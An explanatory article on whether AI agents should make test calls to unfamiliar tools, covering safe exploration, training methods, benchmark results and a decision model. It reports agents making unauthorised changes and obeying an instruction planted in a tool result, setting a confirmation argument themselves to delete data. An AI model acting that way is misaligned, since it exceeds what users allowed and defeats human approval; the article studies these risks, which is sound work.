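# Test calls to unfamiliar tools: a safe-exploration dilemma for AI agents

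## Tool-using agents and calls made to find out what a tool does

A tool-using AI agent is a language model that can act through software. The model itself only produces text, so developers give it a list of tools, which are ordinary pieces of program code, and run a tool whenever the model outputs a call to it. Tools let an agent look up an account, send an email or issue a refund. An agent sometimes encounters a tool it does not understand, and it can call the tool to see what happens. The call may teach the agent what it needed to know, but it may also delete a file or send a message, and some of its effects may be impossible to undo.

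OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, describes tool use in five steps. The developer's application sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model responds with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. The application, not the model, runs the code. It then sends the result back, and the model either writes its final answer or makes another call. These steps are the same whether the tool looks up the weather or refunds an order. If a user asks about the weather in Paris, for example, the model calls `get_weather` with Paris as the location, the tool returns 25 degrees, and the model reports that.

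Before its first call to a tool, a model knows the tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments with their types and permitted values. The Model Context Protocol, a standard through which servers offer tools to language models, uses much the same fields and adds optional annotations about how the tool behaves. Under the protocol, applications must treat those annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The model therefore relies on what someone else chose to write down, which often omits important information. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, observe that the schema a model normally sees leaves out the tool's effect on the world, and that in their own first experiments the annotations often never reached the model.

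OpenAI's guide suggests an "intern test" for tool descriptions, in which the developer checks whether a person could use the function correctly with only the information the model gets. If not, the developer should add answers to the questions that person would ask. The test is useful but optional. Even a sensible developer can create a misleading tool by following other advice in the same guide. If an application always calls `mark_location` after `query_location`, OpenAI recommends moving the marking into the query function to save a step. The function then changes something even though its name describes a lookup, and unless the developer updates the description, an agent has no way to tell.

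An agent cannot always study all its tools in advance. Recent OpenAI models can search a large collection of tools and load one only when a task needs it, and a Model Context Protocol server may change its list of tools over time. An agent can therefore first encounter a tool it needs when it is already partway through a task.

### The terms, at a hotel front desk

A *test call* is a call made to learn what a tool does, not to get a task done. For example, a new hotel receptionist finds a button in the booking software that nobody has explained to him. He makes up a booking for "Test Guest" and presses the button to see what it does. "Test Guest" is a *dummy input*, a value that doesn't refer to anything real. When he later books in the couple waiting at the desk, he makes a *real call*, one that carries out the task.

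Either press can have a *side effect*, which is any change the call makes besides returning a value. If a room disappears from the hotel's website, the receptionist can put it back. If the software also texts every guest that breakfast is off, he can send an apology, but he can't unsend the text. The text is an *irreversible effect*, meaning a change that no available action can undo, or that would take too much money or effort to undo. He was also working on the *live system* (programmers also call it production), which real guests and money depend on, when he could have practised on the copy the hotel keeps for training.

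"Side effect" has two meanings. To a programmer, sending an email is the side effect of a send-email function, even when sending it was the whole point. In ordinary speech, a side effect is something extra that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, leans towards the second sense when it tells the model to minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones". OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, but the changes named in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other subjects. The programmer's sense is the useful one for test calls, because an agent that calls a tool only to learn about it has not asked for any change, so every change is extra.

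The *Model Spec*'s examples of side effects include buying tickets, deleting files, and fetching a web page whose address contains sensitive user data. The last has a side effect even though it appears only to read, because the request sends the data to whoever runs the site.

Kovalenko and Redchych sort tools into four kinds by their effect. A pure tool computes its answer from its arguments without reading or changing anything else, like one that turns "next Friday" into a date. A read tool looks at stored data without changing it. A write tool makes a change that someone can correct later, such as moving a meeting. A destructive tool makes a change that nobody can undo, because it removes data, reaches other people or moves money. They judge whether a tool is destructive by its consequences, so they include sending an email because the recipients have read it, even though the only change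 in the mailbox is a new message in a folder. A person guessing from the word "destructive" would probably misclassify sending an email, and a model might too.

### An agent meets `sync_contacts`

Suppose a user has added new customers to a company's address book and wants an office agent to add them to the newsletter's mailing list. The only tool for the job is `sync_contacts(list_id, mode, notify)`, and its full description is "Syncs contacts with a list."

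This tells the agent very little. The tool might copy the address book into the list, or the list into the address book. One value of `mode` might add the new names while another wipes the list and rebuilds it, but the schema doesn't list the values. `notify` is optional, with no stated default or recipient. The tool fails the intern test badly, and a real intern would ask a colleague. The agent considers calling the tool first with `list_id="test"`, assuming that a list called "test" belongs to nobody.

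One possibility is a harmless error stating that no such list exists and that `mode` must be "merge" or "replace". Nothing has changed, and the agent now knows the permitted values, which the documentation should have given it. Under the Model Context Protocol, tools should report faulty input this way, as an execution error, so that the model can adjust its arguments and try again. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a run in which a model requested a "parent" from a family-history tool, and the error message listed all eight relationships that the tool accepts.

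Or the tool may find no list called "test", silently create one, and return "ok". Deleting an empty list takes a few seconds, so in Kovalenko and Redchych's scheme this is a write and not a disaster. But somebody has to know the list exists to delete it, and "ok" gives the agent no reason to look. The agent may also conclude that the tool works on existing lists, when in this case it created a new one.

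In the worst case, the tool creates the list and copies the entire address book into it. Because `notify` defaults to true, it then sends every contact, including customers, former customers and the company's lawyers, a message saying that they have joined "test". The agent can delete the list afterwards, but not the messages. The dummy input kept the call from touching any real list, but the harm came from an argument the agent had left out.

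The agent cannot tell these three cases apart before it makes the call, because the tool's name, description and schema, and the call itself, are the same in each.

### What a test call is not

An agent can read the documentation for `sync_contacts`, or its source code where it has access, without running the tool and risking an email to someone. The Model Context Protocol separates these steps, with one kind of request to list tools and their descriptions and another to call a tool. Where good documentation exists, reading it first is clearly better. The difficulty arises when the documentation is one vague sentence, out of date, or wrong.

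Retrying a failed call is harder to separate from testing. In a retry, the agent was trying to do the task, got an error, changed an argument and tried again. In *ToolCompass*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this whole pattern of trying a plausible call, seeing an error and revising "tool trialing", a broader term than "test call". Gao and colleagues use a training method that divides the process into two phases. The agent first goes through a trial phase, in which it makes each call to investigate and not to attempt a solution, and then an execution phase, in which it works on the task and corrects its mistakes as they appear. Calls in the trial phase are test calls, while corrections in the execution phase are retries.

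Their worked example also shows that a test call doesn't need a dummy input. The question is how many more letters Lori Lyons's first name has than the first name of another person's sibling. To see how a tool called `extract_first_name` works, the agent first tries it on "Lori Lyons", the name from the question, and gets back "Lori". The call was safe because the tool seems only to compute on the text it receives. If the agent had tested a tool that sends messages with the same input, Lori Lyons would have received one.

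The distinction between a test and a retry is not always clear, because a failed real call can also be informative. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) offers a workable rule for labelling an agent's steps. A first reasonable attempt that fails can count as exploratory if the agent learns something useful from the failure. Repeating the failed approach without meaningful change counts as noise.

An agent that retries a call also risks repeating one that had already gone through. Kovalenko and Redchych cite Li (2026), who found that frontier agents repeated a write in 56 to 74 per cent of episodes in which the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. Those agents may have known what the tool did, but they were mistaken about whether it had already done it, whereas an agent making a test call does not know what effect the call will have.

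A developer's test of an agent differs from a test call, in which the agent tests an unfamiliar tool. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks and checked by program whether each model changed only what the user had authorised. In one kind of task, the user asks the agent to move a review meeting to 11am. Outside partners are on the invitation, and the agent fails if it sends them rescheduling notices that the user didn't request. Of 2,211 runs, 15.2 per cent included at least one unauthorised change. That figure describes how agents behave during ordinary work, rather than during test calls.

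An agent might make a test call during a developer's test, where no real customer is at risk, but it shouldn't count on that. The *Model Spec* tells the model to act as though side effects will be real unless someone has explicitly instructed it otherwise, even when it is probably in a simulation.

All of these distinctions except the first depend on why somebody made the call, but `sync_contacts` receives only a list name and runs its code. The same people get the email whether or not the agent meant the call as a test.

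### The dilemma, and its older name

An agent can learn what an unfamiliar tool does by calling it. But the call runs the tool, so if the effect can't be undone, the agent may find this out only after causing it.

Gao and colleagues found that practice with unfamiliar tools makes agents better at their tasks, so a ban on trying tools they don't understand would lose that benefit. They also warn that a model in the habit of exploring unknown tools may be unsafe to deploy when some of those tools modify data. Whether a given test is worth making depends on how likely the tool is to be harmful, how much of the harm the test itself would do, and how much the agent would learn from it, so neither always testing nor never testing looks right as a general rule.

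The problem is older than language-model agents and comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting. At each step the program is in some *state*, its current situation, and picks an *action*. This leads to a new state and earns a *reward*, a number that measures how well things went. For a program learning a video game, the state might be the picture on the screen, the actions the buttons, and the reward the points. Nobody gives the program the right moves. It tries buttons, many of them useless at first, and gradually favours the ones that lead to more reward in the long run. To learn, it has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, which researchers call *exploration*.

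In reinforcement learning, *safe exploration* is the general problem of learning about an environment by acting in it while avoiding unacceptable or irreparable harm. Bad exploration does little harm in a video game, where the character dies and the game restarts, but a robot learning to walk beside a staircase can't undo a fall.

The same vocabulary fits tools fairly well, and Fang and colleagues use it to describe a tool-using agent. The state contains the user's request, the interaction history and the specifications of the available tools. An action is either a reply in words or a tool call, and an observation is what comes back, such as a result or an error message. Calling `sync_contacts` with `list_id="test"` is an exploratory action in this sense.

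The comparison isn't perfect. The game-playing program explores during training, over perhaps millions of attempts, and each attempt adjusts the program slightly. The office agent has finished training and explores on the job, in its employer's address book, and what it learns usually stays in the record of that conversation. Unlike a beginner at a video game, it also has a lot of prior knowledge about what software tends to do. A model that has read thousands of manuals should at least suspect that an argument called `notify` might send someone a message.

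## What agents gain by trying unfamiliar tools

General knowledge of software helps an agent guess what a tool does, but it can also mislead. Gao and colleagues describe a question that needs a new tool, `jokes_of_the_day`. The model also has `search`, which it used often in training but which finds nothing relevant here. It may call `search` anyway and answer wrongly, even though one call to the new tool would have shown what that tool returns.

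Researchers train agents to try unfamiliar tools, and the trained agents usually complete more tasks. But the training mostly takes place where a bad trial does no lasting harm, and the rewards mostly penalize a trial only for the turns or calls it uses, regardless of its other effects.

Without such training, language models tend to explore too little. *Failing to Explore* (2026) gave models a limited number of tries at several search problems. On every problem, the models did worse than simple programs that explored and then used what they had found. When the task was to find the highest value of a hidden function, the models often settled early on a lower peak and spent most of their remaining tries near it.

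### Testing a tool before using it

ToolMaster, a two-phase training method from Gao and colleagues, begins by giving a task and a set of tools to a large "teacher" model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The prompt requires the teacher to call tools with sample inputs before it starts on the task. In each step of this trial phase, the teacher writes down a guess about a tool, makes a call to test the guess, and reads the result. In the execution phase, it does the task and corrects its errors.

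The researchers keep a run only if it solved the task and the teacher made a plan, tested a tool and checked its results. A test on the user's real data counts if the teacher's written reasoning shows that the call was meant as a test. They then train a smaller model to imitate the remaining runs, which come from a set of 1,500 queries.

After that, the small model practises on 800 more queries through reinforcement learning. It makes four attempts at each query, and the training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely in future. (This technique is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, and most of the agents in this section use it.) An attempt's reward is

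$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correct}}$$

where each part is either 0 or 1. The agent gets the first point for laying out its reasoning and calls as instructed, and the second if a judge model decides that the final answer resolves the query. The number of trials doesn't enter into the reward, and neither does anything those trials changed.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on StableToolBench, a benchmark of questions that an agent answers by calling online services. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, solved 43.4 per cent of the questions before training and 66.4 per cent afterwards, ahead of the much larger GPT-4o at 60.2 per cent. It also improved on two benchmarks it hadn't trained on. On TMDB, a set of questions about films, its score rose from 69 to 86 per cent. On ToolHop, where the answer from one tool becomes the input to the next, its score rose from 16.7 to 37.4 per cent,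 though GPT-4o did better at 45.3 per cent.

The trials themselves account for only part of this improvement. Gao and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and retrained Qwen2.5-7B:

| Version of the training | StableToolBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 66.37 |
| Example runs with correct solutions only, no trial-and-execution | 61.50 |
| Reinforcement learning without imitation | 58.52 |
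| Imitation without reinforcement learning | 59.72 |
| Imitation only, no trial phase in the example runs | 55.37 |
| Imitation only, no self-correction in the example runs | 56.15 |

The score fell from 66.37 to 61.50 when the whole trial-and-execution pattern was removed from the examples, but that pattern includes self-correction as well as test calls. The scores of 59.72 and 55.37 are a better measure of test calls because only the trial phase differs between them. By this comparison, test calls add about four points, but for a model that has not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues did not run the full method with only the trial phase removed, so it is unknown how much test calls contribute to the final score.

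The trained model made 5.78 calls per question on average, up from 2.71 before training, but more calls alone would not explain the result. ToolLLM, an older method without a trial phase, made nearly as many calls (5.64) and solved only 52.9 per cent of questions.

### Useful trials and wasted ones

Trials can also use up turns that an agent needs for its task, because the number of turns is usually limited. Fang and colleagues studied this in AppWorld, which *ProST* (2025) describes as a set of simplified versions of nine everyday apps, such as Gmail, Spotify and the payment app Venmo. An agent operates them by writing code. Fang and colleagues trained agents on tasks that never involved Amazon or Gmail, then tested them on 417 tasks that needed at least one of those two apps and 168 that needed neither. The agents had 40 turns per task.

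Ordinary reinforcement learning gives every call in a successful run the same credit, so it encourages pointless calls as well as the ones that solved the task. Qu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *MatchTIR* by rewarding individual calls. Their method pairs the agent's calls with those in a reference solution, and in the version that Fang and colleagues tested in *HiDiffTIR* (2026), only paired calls earn a reward. A reference solution consists of the calls that solve the task, so a test call will normally be unpaired and earn nothing.

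With Qwen3.5-9B, MatchTIR completed 75.6 per cent of the tasks on familiar apps, against 70.8 per cent for ordinary GRPO. On tasks that needed the unfamiliar apps, Amazon or Gmail, GRPO did better, with 61.2 per cent against 58.3 for MatchTIR. The MatchTIR agents made fewer calls on these tasks, about 21 on average compared with 32 for GRPO. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sorted the calls by purpose and counted 4.2 useful trials per task for MatchTIR and 10.5 for GRPO. The difference of three percentage points is modest, about a dozen tasks out of 417, but the gap was the same size with a smaller model.

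Fang and colleagues' method, ToolCompass, tries to steer trials towards plausible tools rather than reduce the number of trials. As a model processes a call, it computes a list of numbers that represents the call internally. The method starts from the observation that, after ordinary training, these representations were similar for calls to the same app, even when the calls did quite different things, but dissimilar for searches in different apps. Learning to search Spotify therefore gave an agent little help when it first had to use Amazon's search tool, and it often tried unrelated tools first.

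To change this, Fang and colleagues had a model sort AppWorld's tools into 14 functions, such as sending, deleting and transferring money. Each function $k$ gets a direction $\mu_k$ in the space of representations, and each call gets a direction $z$. The probability that the call belongs to function $k$ is then

$$p(k \mid z) = \frac{\exp(\mu_k \cdot z/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\mu_j \cdot z/\tau)}$$

The product $\mu_k \cdot z$ is largest when the two directions coincide, and $\tau$, set to 0.4, controls how strongly the probability favors the closest function. Alongside the usual task reward, training raises this probability for the correct function, which pulls all searches together regardless of app. Another term pushes different functions apart. The method needs function labels only for the training tools, so Amazon and Gmail remained new to the agent.

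With Qwen3.5-9B, success on the tasks that needed those two apps rose from 61.15 per cent under GRPO to 70.02 per cent under ToolCompass. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was prompted but not trained on AppWorld, completed 63.1 per cent. ToolCompass also cut unproductive trials from 12.8 to 4.1 per task and raised useful ones from 10.5 to 12.6.

Fang and colleagues also trained ToolMaster on their benchmarks, where it did much worse than in Gao and colleagues' own tests. On the tasks with unseen apps it reached 61.87 per cent, less than a point above GRPO. On FTRL, a question-answering benchmark, it scored 54.96 on questions that needed unseen tools, while GRPO scored 61.20. That last comparison uses only 32 questions, and Fang and colleagues were proposing a rival method, so they had less reason to get the best out of ToolMaster. Still, trying unfamiliar tools doesn't guarantee that an agent will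 do better with them, and it seems to matter a lot which tools it tries.

### Exploring with no task at all

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured exploration separately from success at a task. They placed agents in three text simulations (a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game), gave them no task, and let them explore for up to 100 steps. For each simulation, a program read the internal state and listed *checkpoints*, which are places the agent can reach, objects it can find and actions that work. The agent's score, exploration checkpoint coverage, is the fraction it discovers:

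$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{checkpoints discovered}}{\text{all checkpoints}}$$

An agent that finds 10 of 40 checkpoints has 25 per cent coverage. The agent gets credit for an action only after performing it successfully. For a drawer, that means opening it, which is harmless. Under the same rule, the office agent in the earlier example would have to run `sync_contacts` to earn credit.

Ordinary training on tasks made the models explore less. Averaged over the three simulations, Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 28.5 to 18.8 per cent, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 22.2 to 12.6 per cent. In one household simulation, a model trained only on tasks looked around the bedroom once and then stopped. But Claude Opus 4.5, a frontier model from November 2025, covered 89.5 per cent with no extra training. The lack of exploration these papers describe may therefore be mainly a problem with small models.

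Ye and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of practice, with one exploration attempt for every five task attempts, and rewarded exploration by its coverage. Qwen3-4B's average success rate on tasks rose from 73.9 to 77.2 per cent, and to 79.5 per cent when the agent could explore first and take a written summary of its findings into the task. Exploring first did not help the model trained only on tasks, and the untrained model did slightly worse with it. Poor exploration leaves an agent with incomplete or useless notes, which can be worse than having none.

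The exploration prompt instructs the agent to track which actions are reversible, and to execute an action and watch the result rather than assume how it behaves. An agent that follows both instructions will discover that an action is irreversible by taking it. This hardly matters in the simulated bedroom, where the agent can put a book back on the bed.

Ye and colleagues recognise that agents that explore better could behave unexpectedly in other settings. For practical use, they recommend permission controls, monitoring, constrained environments and human oversight of high-stakes actions. Gao and colleagues call for strict guardrails or sandboxes when an agent like theirs works in high-stakes settings.

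### Why mistakes in training do not last

The three text simulations are not connected to anything outside them. AppWorld is not connected to the real companies either, so an agent can order headphones from its version of Amazon without anyone paying for them or shipping them.

AppWorld also almost certainly returns to its starting state after each attempt, though this is inferred from how the training works. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), which uses the same environment, explains that training has to revisit a limited pool of tasks many times. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the agent went through 90 training tasks ten times and attempted each task six times per pass, for a total of 60 attempts per task. Automatic tests checked the apps' data at the end of every attempt. If one attempt's changes had stayed in place, the next would have started with messages already sent or money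 already moved, and the tests would have been a poor measure of what the agent did in that attempt.

It is less clear whether ToolMaster's trial calls reached real services. Its training queries came from ToolBench, a benchmark built on real online services. Gao and colleagues evaluated their agents on a more stable version, described in *StableToolBench* (2024). Its server first looks for a stored reply to the same call. If there is none, it contacts the real service, and if the service is unavailable, a language model generates a plausible reply. Gao and colleagues do not specify which server answered the calls during training, so some trials may have reached real services. Their two other benchmarks carry less risk, since TMDB simulates a film database and ToolHop's tools run on the researchers' own machine.

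The main reason for these arrangements seems to be stability rather than safety. According to *LiveMCPBench* (2025), most benchmarks for tool use rely on simulated services because real ones are unstable, and a tool that changes or disappears makes results hard to compare. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) therefore trains a model on records of real calls to imitate the services' replies.

An agent that practises on stored or imitated replies may not learn how a call affects other people. If the original call sent someone an email and returned "ok", an agent practising on the stored reply gets the same "ok", but no email is sent. The agent can learn what to type and what comes back, but it has no chance to learn that the original call reached a person.

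### What a trial costs during training

ToolMaster's reward doesn't penalize calls, but other methods do. FTRL's score is the harmonic mean of the number of sub-questions solved per call and the share of required sub-questions solved. An agent that answers all three required sub-questions with three calls scores 1. If it first makes three test calls, the number solved per call falls to one half and the score falls to about 0.67, whatever those test calls did. *Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning* (2025) also counts calls, and trains a model to prefer the correct run that used the fewest.

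AppWorld is a partial exception, because its tests check the final state of the apps. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent's reward on an AppWorld task is the fraction of the task's tests that it passes. If a trial leaves behind a change that makes a test fail, the agent loses some reward. But the most it can lose is the reward for that one attempt. It would lose as much by running out of turns as by paying a stranger, and the money is back in the account when the next attempt begins.

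In one of Fang and colleagues' example runs, the user wants $200 earbuds with the cheaper of two kinds of gift wrapping. The ToolCompass agent puts the earbuds in the cart, then calls `place_order(1, 1)`, which means payment card 1 and delivery address 1, without having looked up either number. The shop rejects both because they don't belong to the user's account, and the agent then finds the right ones and places the order. The GRPO agent also tries `place_order(1, 1)`.

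The judge model labelled this a useful trial, and in AppWorld it was, because the agent learned from the error what it needed to find out. But if the account had contained a card 1 and an address 1, the order would have gone through, perhaps on the wrong card and to the wrong house. The judge's instructions cover whether a call produced new information relevant to the task, but not what the call would have done if it had succeeded.

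### From training to live systems

An agent trained this way might make test calls too readily on a live system. During training, trying an unfamiliar tool often led to a reward and seldom to a penalty that reflected the harm a real call could do, which could strengthen the habit of making test calls. An agent in an office may also have no clear sign that the address book it is using is real.

The inference may not hold, however. Before this training, a model probably already treats a tool with "delete" in its name as riskier than one with "search", and a few hundred practice tasks may not change that. AppWorld's tests may discourage the most careless calls. Developers of commercial agents also train their models to be careful about side effects, training that the small research models may lack. And most of the tools in ToolMaster's benchmarks look things up or compute an answer, so the habit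 of trying them may not extend to tools that send messages or make payments.

Gao and colleagues, Fang and colleagues, and Ye and colleagues don't report tests on live systems, so their papers can't settle the matter, but a sandbox experiment could. Researchers could give the same model, before and after exploration training, a set of vaguely described tools, some of which send messages or delete records, and count how often each version calls a harmful tool just to see what it does. They would also need to check that the agent didn't know it was in a sandbox, and to include tools that are harmless only while an agent is trying them out.

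If the trained version did turn out to be more reckless, developers could reduce its reward depending on what a trial changed and whether anyone could undo it. They would then have to decide how much harm to accept in exchange for a piece of information. This could be better than reducing exploration overall, since MatchTIR's agents made fewer trials and then completed fewer of the tasks that involved new apps.

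## The dilemma as an argument and as a calculation

Before anyone can decide how much harm to accept in exchange for information, there is an argument to deal with. It suggests that an agent has no safe way to learn about an unfamiliar tool, and it has three premises:

1. The tool's description, and anything else the agent can inspect, leave it unsure whether a call has an irreversible effect.
2. Only running the tool would settle the question.
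3. Any run may trigger the effect.

So the agent cannot find out whether the tool is safe without taking the risk it wants to avoid.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. This is often possible, because no premise is true of every tool.

### What an agent can learn by reading

Tool descriptions are unreliable often enough to matter. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Model Context Protocol servers and used a language model to compare each tool's description with its code. The two did not match in 9.93 per cent of the tools, and another 11.3 per cent had no description.

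Most of the mismatches were not dangerous. The most common kind was a description that overstated what the tool does, such as one that mentions searching local and cloud files when the tool searches only local ones. But 24.8 per cent of the mismatches, or about 2.5 per cent of all the tools, were undeclared side effects. Shi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a weather tool that also saves the city the user asked about, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. An agent can therefore read a clear description and still be wrong about what the tool changes. Few such effects are disasters, so 2.5 per cent is not an estimate of how many tools are harmful.

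The same research also shows how much an agent could learn from code alone, because the checker never ran a tool. It collected the tool's main function, the helper functions it calls, and sensitive operations such as web requests. It then asked a model whether the description matched the code and, separately, whether the two conflicted. If the answers were inconsistent, a further prompt decided between them.

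People checked 400 of the verdicts and found 5 errors among 200 tools that the checker had passed and 8 among 200 that it had flagged. Shi and colleagues calculate from this sample that the checker catches 97 per cent of mismatches. That figure is too high because flagged tools made up half the sample but are much rarer in the full collection. If 5 in every 200 passed tools in the full collection were also errors, the checker missed about 380 mismatches, or roughly one in six. This estimate is rough because it is based on five errors, but reading the code would still have caught most of the mismatches.

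An agent can do this only if it can read the tool's code, and it often can't, because the tool runs on someone else's server. Even the complete code may not be enough. If a tool sends a request to a payment company, its code shows the request but not what the company does with it.

### Asking someone who knows

The argument fails if the tool's developer or a previous user is available and knows the answer, because the agent can then settle the question by asking instead of running the tool. The hotel receptionist could have asked a colleague about the button without texting any guests.

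But many agents work in software that doesn't require them to ask anyone. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, read the source code of 41 popular open-source applications and developer kits that connect models to tools. By default, 32 had no approval step for an ordinary tool call, including 16 of the 25 applications. The researchers then paired the applications with a sample of 269 destructive tools. In 60.7 per cent of the pairs, weighted to reflect the sampling, the tool could run without a person's approval. Adding seven closed-source applications lowered this to 47.5 per cent. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but it doesn't enforce this.

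Some tools take confirmation as an argument, such as `confirm=true`, which the model can fill in itself. In one experiment, Yao and colleagues planted an instruction in the text returned by a tool, telling the model to delete an extra note. The instruction didn't mention the confirmation argument, but models set it themselves and succeeded in 127 of 169 attempts to delete the note.

An approval prompt may not help much even when a person sees it. A manager asked to allow `sync_contacts` with `list_id="test"` may know no more about the tool than the agent does, and the word "test" makes the call look harmless. If applications asked about every tool not marked as safe, the share of pairs that run without approval would fall from 60.7 to 5.4 per cent, but users would also see a prompt in 82.6 per cent of the pairs where the tool had looked destructive but wasn't, up from 32.5 per cent. People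 who get that many needless prompts will probably stop reading them.

### Copies, dry runs and harmless inputs

The claim that any run may trigger the effect is false if the agent can run the tool on a faithful, isolated copy of the system. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) illustrate this under ideal conditions in *Agents' Last Doubt*. They saved the state of ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for testing agents, at 1,036 points where an agent had to decide what to do. For each kind of action available, they made a fresh copy of the saved state, forced the agent to take that action, and let it finish the task. They could therefore see the results of an irreversible action and still go back to the moment before it.

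They could do this because ToolSandbox is a program they control. An office agent usually can't copy the service that sends the company's email, and even a copy wouldn't show how customers would react to a strange message.

A dry run has the advantage of needing no copy. Yao and colleagues suggest that if a destructive tool cannot get a person's confirmation, it could return a preview instead of acting. If `sync_contacts` had a working preview mode, the agent should use it. But the agent may have only the tool's description as evidence that the preview changes nothing. If it has reason to doubt that description, it should also have some doubt about the preview. Still, a developer who wrote a preview mode has probably thought about the danger, so a preview lowers the risk considerably.

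Choosing harmless inputs has a similar problem. To know which inputs are safe for `sync_contacts`, the agent would have to know what the tool does with them, which is what it is trying to find out. Some inputs are safe because they are invalid and the software rejects them before the tool's code runs. The agent learns from these which arguments are valid, but not what the tool does with them.

So the argument works only when the agent can't read the tool's code, can't ask anyone who understands it, and has no usable copy or trustworthy preview. Such tools exist, and under stricter assumptions there are theorems about what no agent can safely learn by trying. But even for these tools, the argument shows only that testing carries some risk. The premise that any run *may* trigger the effect is true whether the chance is one in two or one in a million, and an agent should treat those cases differently.

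### The value of a test call

In decision theory, the *value of information* is the benefit of learning something before making a choice. *ToolGate* (2026) applies the idea to tool calls in general: an agent should seek outside evidence only when it expects the improvement in its final result to outweigh the downsides of getting that evidence. For a test call, the downsides must include any harm the test itself does.

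The following model is a simple illustration of the dilemma, not a published result, and its numbers are made up. It uses seven quantities:

- $p$ is the chance that the tool is harmful.
- $G$ is the gain from a successful real call.
- $L$ is the loss from a harmful real call.
- $c$ is the cost of testing in time and money, which the agent pays whether or not the tool is harmful.
- $s$, the *detection rate*, is the chance that a test call reveals a harmful tool as harmful.
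- $f$, the *false alarm rate*, is the chance that a test call makes a harmless tool look harmful.
- $\lambda$, the *harm share*, is the harm a test call does with a harmful tool, as a fraction of the harm a real call would do.

Suppose that the harm from a test call and the harm from a real call add up, and that an agent which tests goes on to make the real call only if the test raises no alarm. If the agent abstains, meaning that it leaves this part of the task undone, it gains and loses nothing, so abstaining is worth 0. Making the real call directly is worth

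$$(1-p)G - pL$$

If the agent tests first, it always pays $c$. A harmless tool passes the test with chance $1-f$, and the agent then gains $G$. A harmful tool does harm $\lambda L$ during the test. With chance $1-s$ the test also misses the problem, and the real call adds the full loss $L$. Testing first is therefore worth

$$-c + (1-p)(1-f)G - p(\lambda + 1 - s)L$$

Subtracting the value of the direct call from this leaves

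$$p(s-\lambda)L - c - (1-p)fG$$

so testing beats calling directly only if

$$p(s-\lambda)L > c + (1-p)fG$$

The left side is the expected loss the test prevents minus the expected harm it does. The right side is the cost of testing plus the gains the agent loses to false alarms. The right side can't be negative, so $s$ must be larger than $\lambda$. If a test does 30 per cent of the harm of a real call, it has to catch more than 30 per cent of harmful tools, however large the possible loss.

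Now let $p=0.05$, $G=10$, $L=1000$, $c=0.1$ and $f=0.05$. The tool is probably safe, but a harmful call would lose 100 times as much as a successful one would gain.

| Choice | Harm share λ | Detection rate s | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | – | – | 0 |
| Call directly | – | – | −40.5 |
| Test first | 0 | 0.9 | +3.9 |
| Test first | 0.05 | 0.9 | +1.4 |
| Test first | 1 | 0.9 | −46.1 |
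| Test first | 0 | 0.8 | −1.1 |

With $s=0.9$, testing is better than abstaining only when $\lambda$ is below about 0.08. If the test does as much harm as the real call, testing is even worse than calling directly, because the agent may do the full harm twice.

An agent should compare testing with abstaining as well as with a direct call. With these numbers, a test that does half the harm is worth −21.1, which is better than a direct call, and the same is true of any test with $\lambda$ below about 0.89. An agent that compares testing only with a direct call would therefore approve many tests when it would do better to abstain.

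The test in the last row of the table does no harm but is still not worth making, because even its best possible result cannot justify the real call. A direct call is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is below $G/(G+L)$, which is 0.99 per cent here. When $s=0.9$, a test without an alarm lowers the chance of harm from 5 per cent to about 0.55 per cent, so the agent can go ahead. When $s=0.8$, the chance falls only to about 1.1 per cent, which is still too high.

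Doctors have the same problem when they decide whether to treat a patient, send the patient home or order a test first. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB*, a paper on a tuberculosis test, explains that a final test is useful only if its result could move the probability of disease across the threshold for treatment. According to *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, Pauker and Kassirer showed that an imperfect test creates two thresholds, and that testing is the best choice when the probability of disease is between them.

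The tool model also has two thresholds. With $\lambda=0$ and $s=0.9$, the agent should call directly if $p$ is below about 0.07 per cent, abstain if it is above about 8.6 per cent, and test in between. A higher $\lambda$ narrows this range. With $\lambda=0.5$, testing is best only between about 0.15 and 1.5 per cent, and by $\lambda=0.85$ it is never best. So a fairly harmful test can sometimes be the right choice, but only for a tool the agent already has good reason to think is safe.

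Medical models can also include the harm of the test, as *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* does. But a chest X-ray exposes healthy and ill patients to the same radiation, whereas the harm share applies only when the tool is harmful, and a worse tool is more dangerous to test.

### Where the model's assumptions fail

Some harms can happen only once. If a test call wipes the mailing list, a real call can't wipe it again, so adding the two harms counts the same loss twice. Suppose instead that the total harm can never exceed $L$. Testing then beats calling directly if

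$$ps(1-\lambda)L > c + (1-p)fG$$

and $\lambda$ has to be below 1 rather than below $s$. This matters less than one might expect when the alternative is to abstain. In the example, the break-even point moves only from about 0.08 to 0.09. Messages are different, because a customer who gets two wrong emails is worse off than a customer who gets one.

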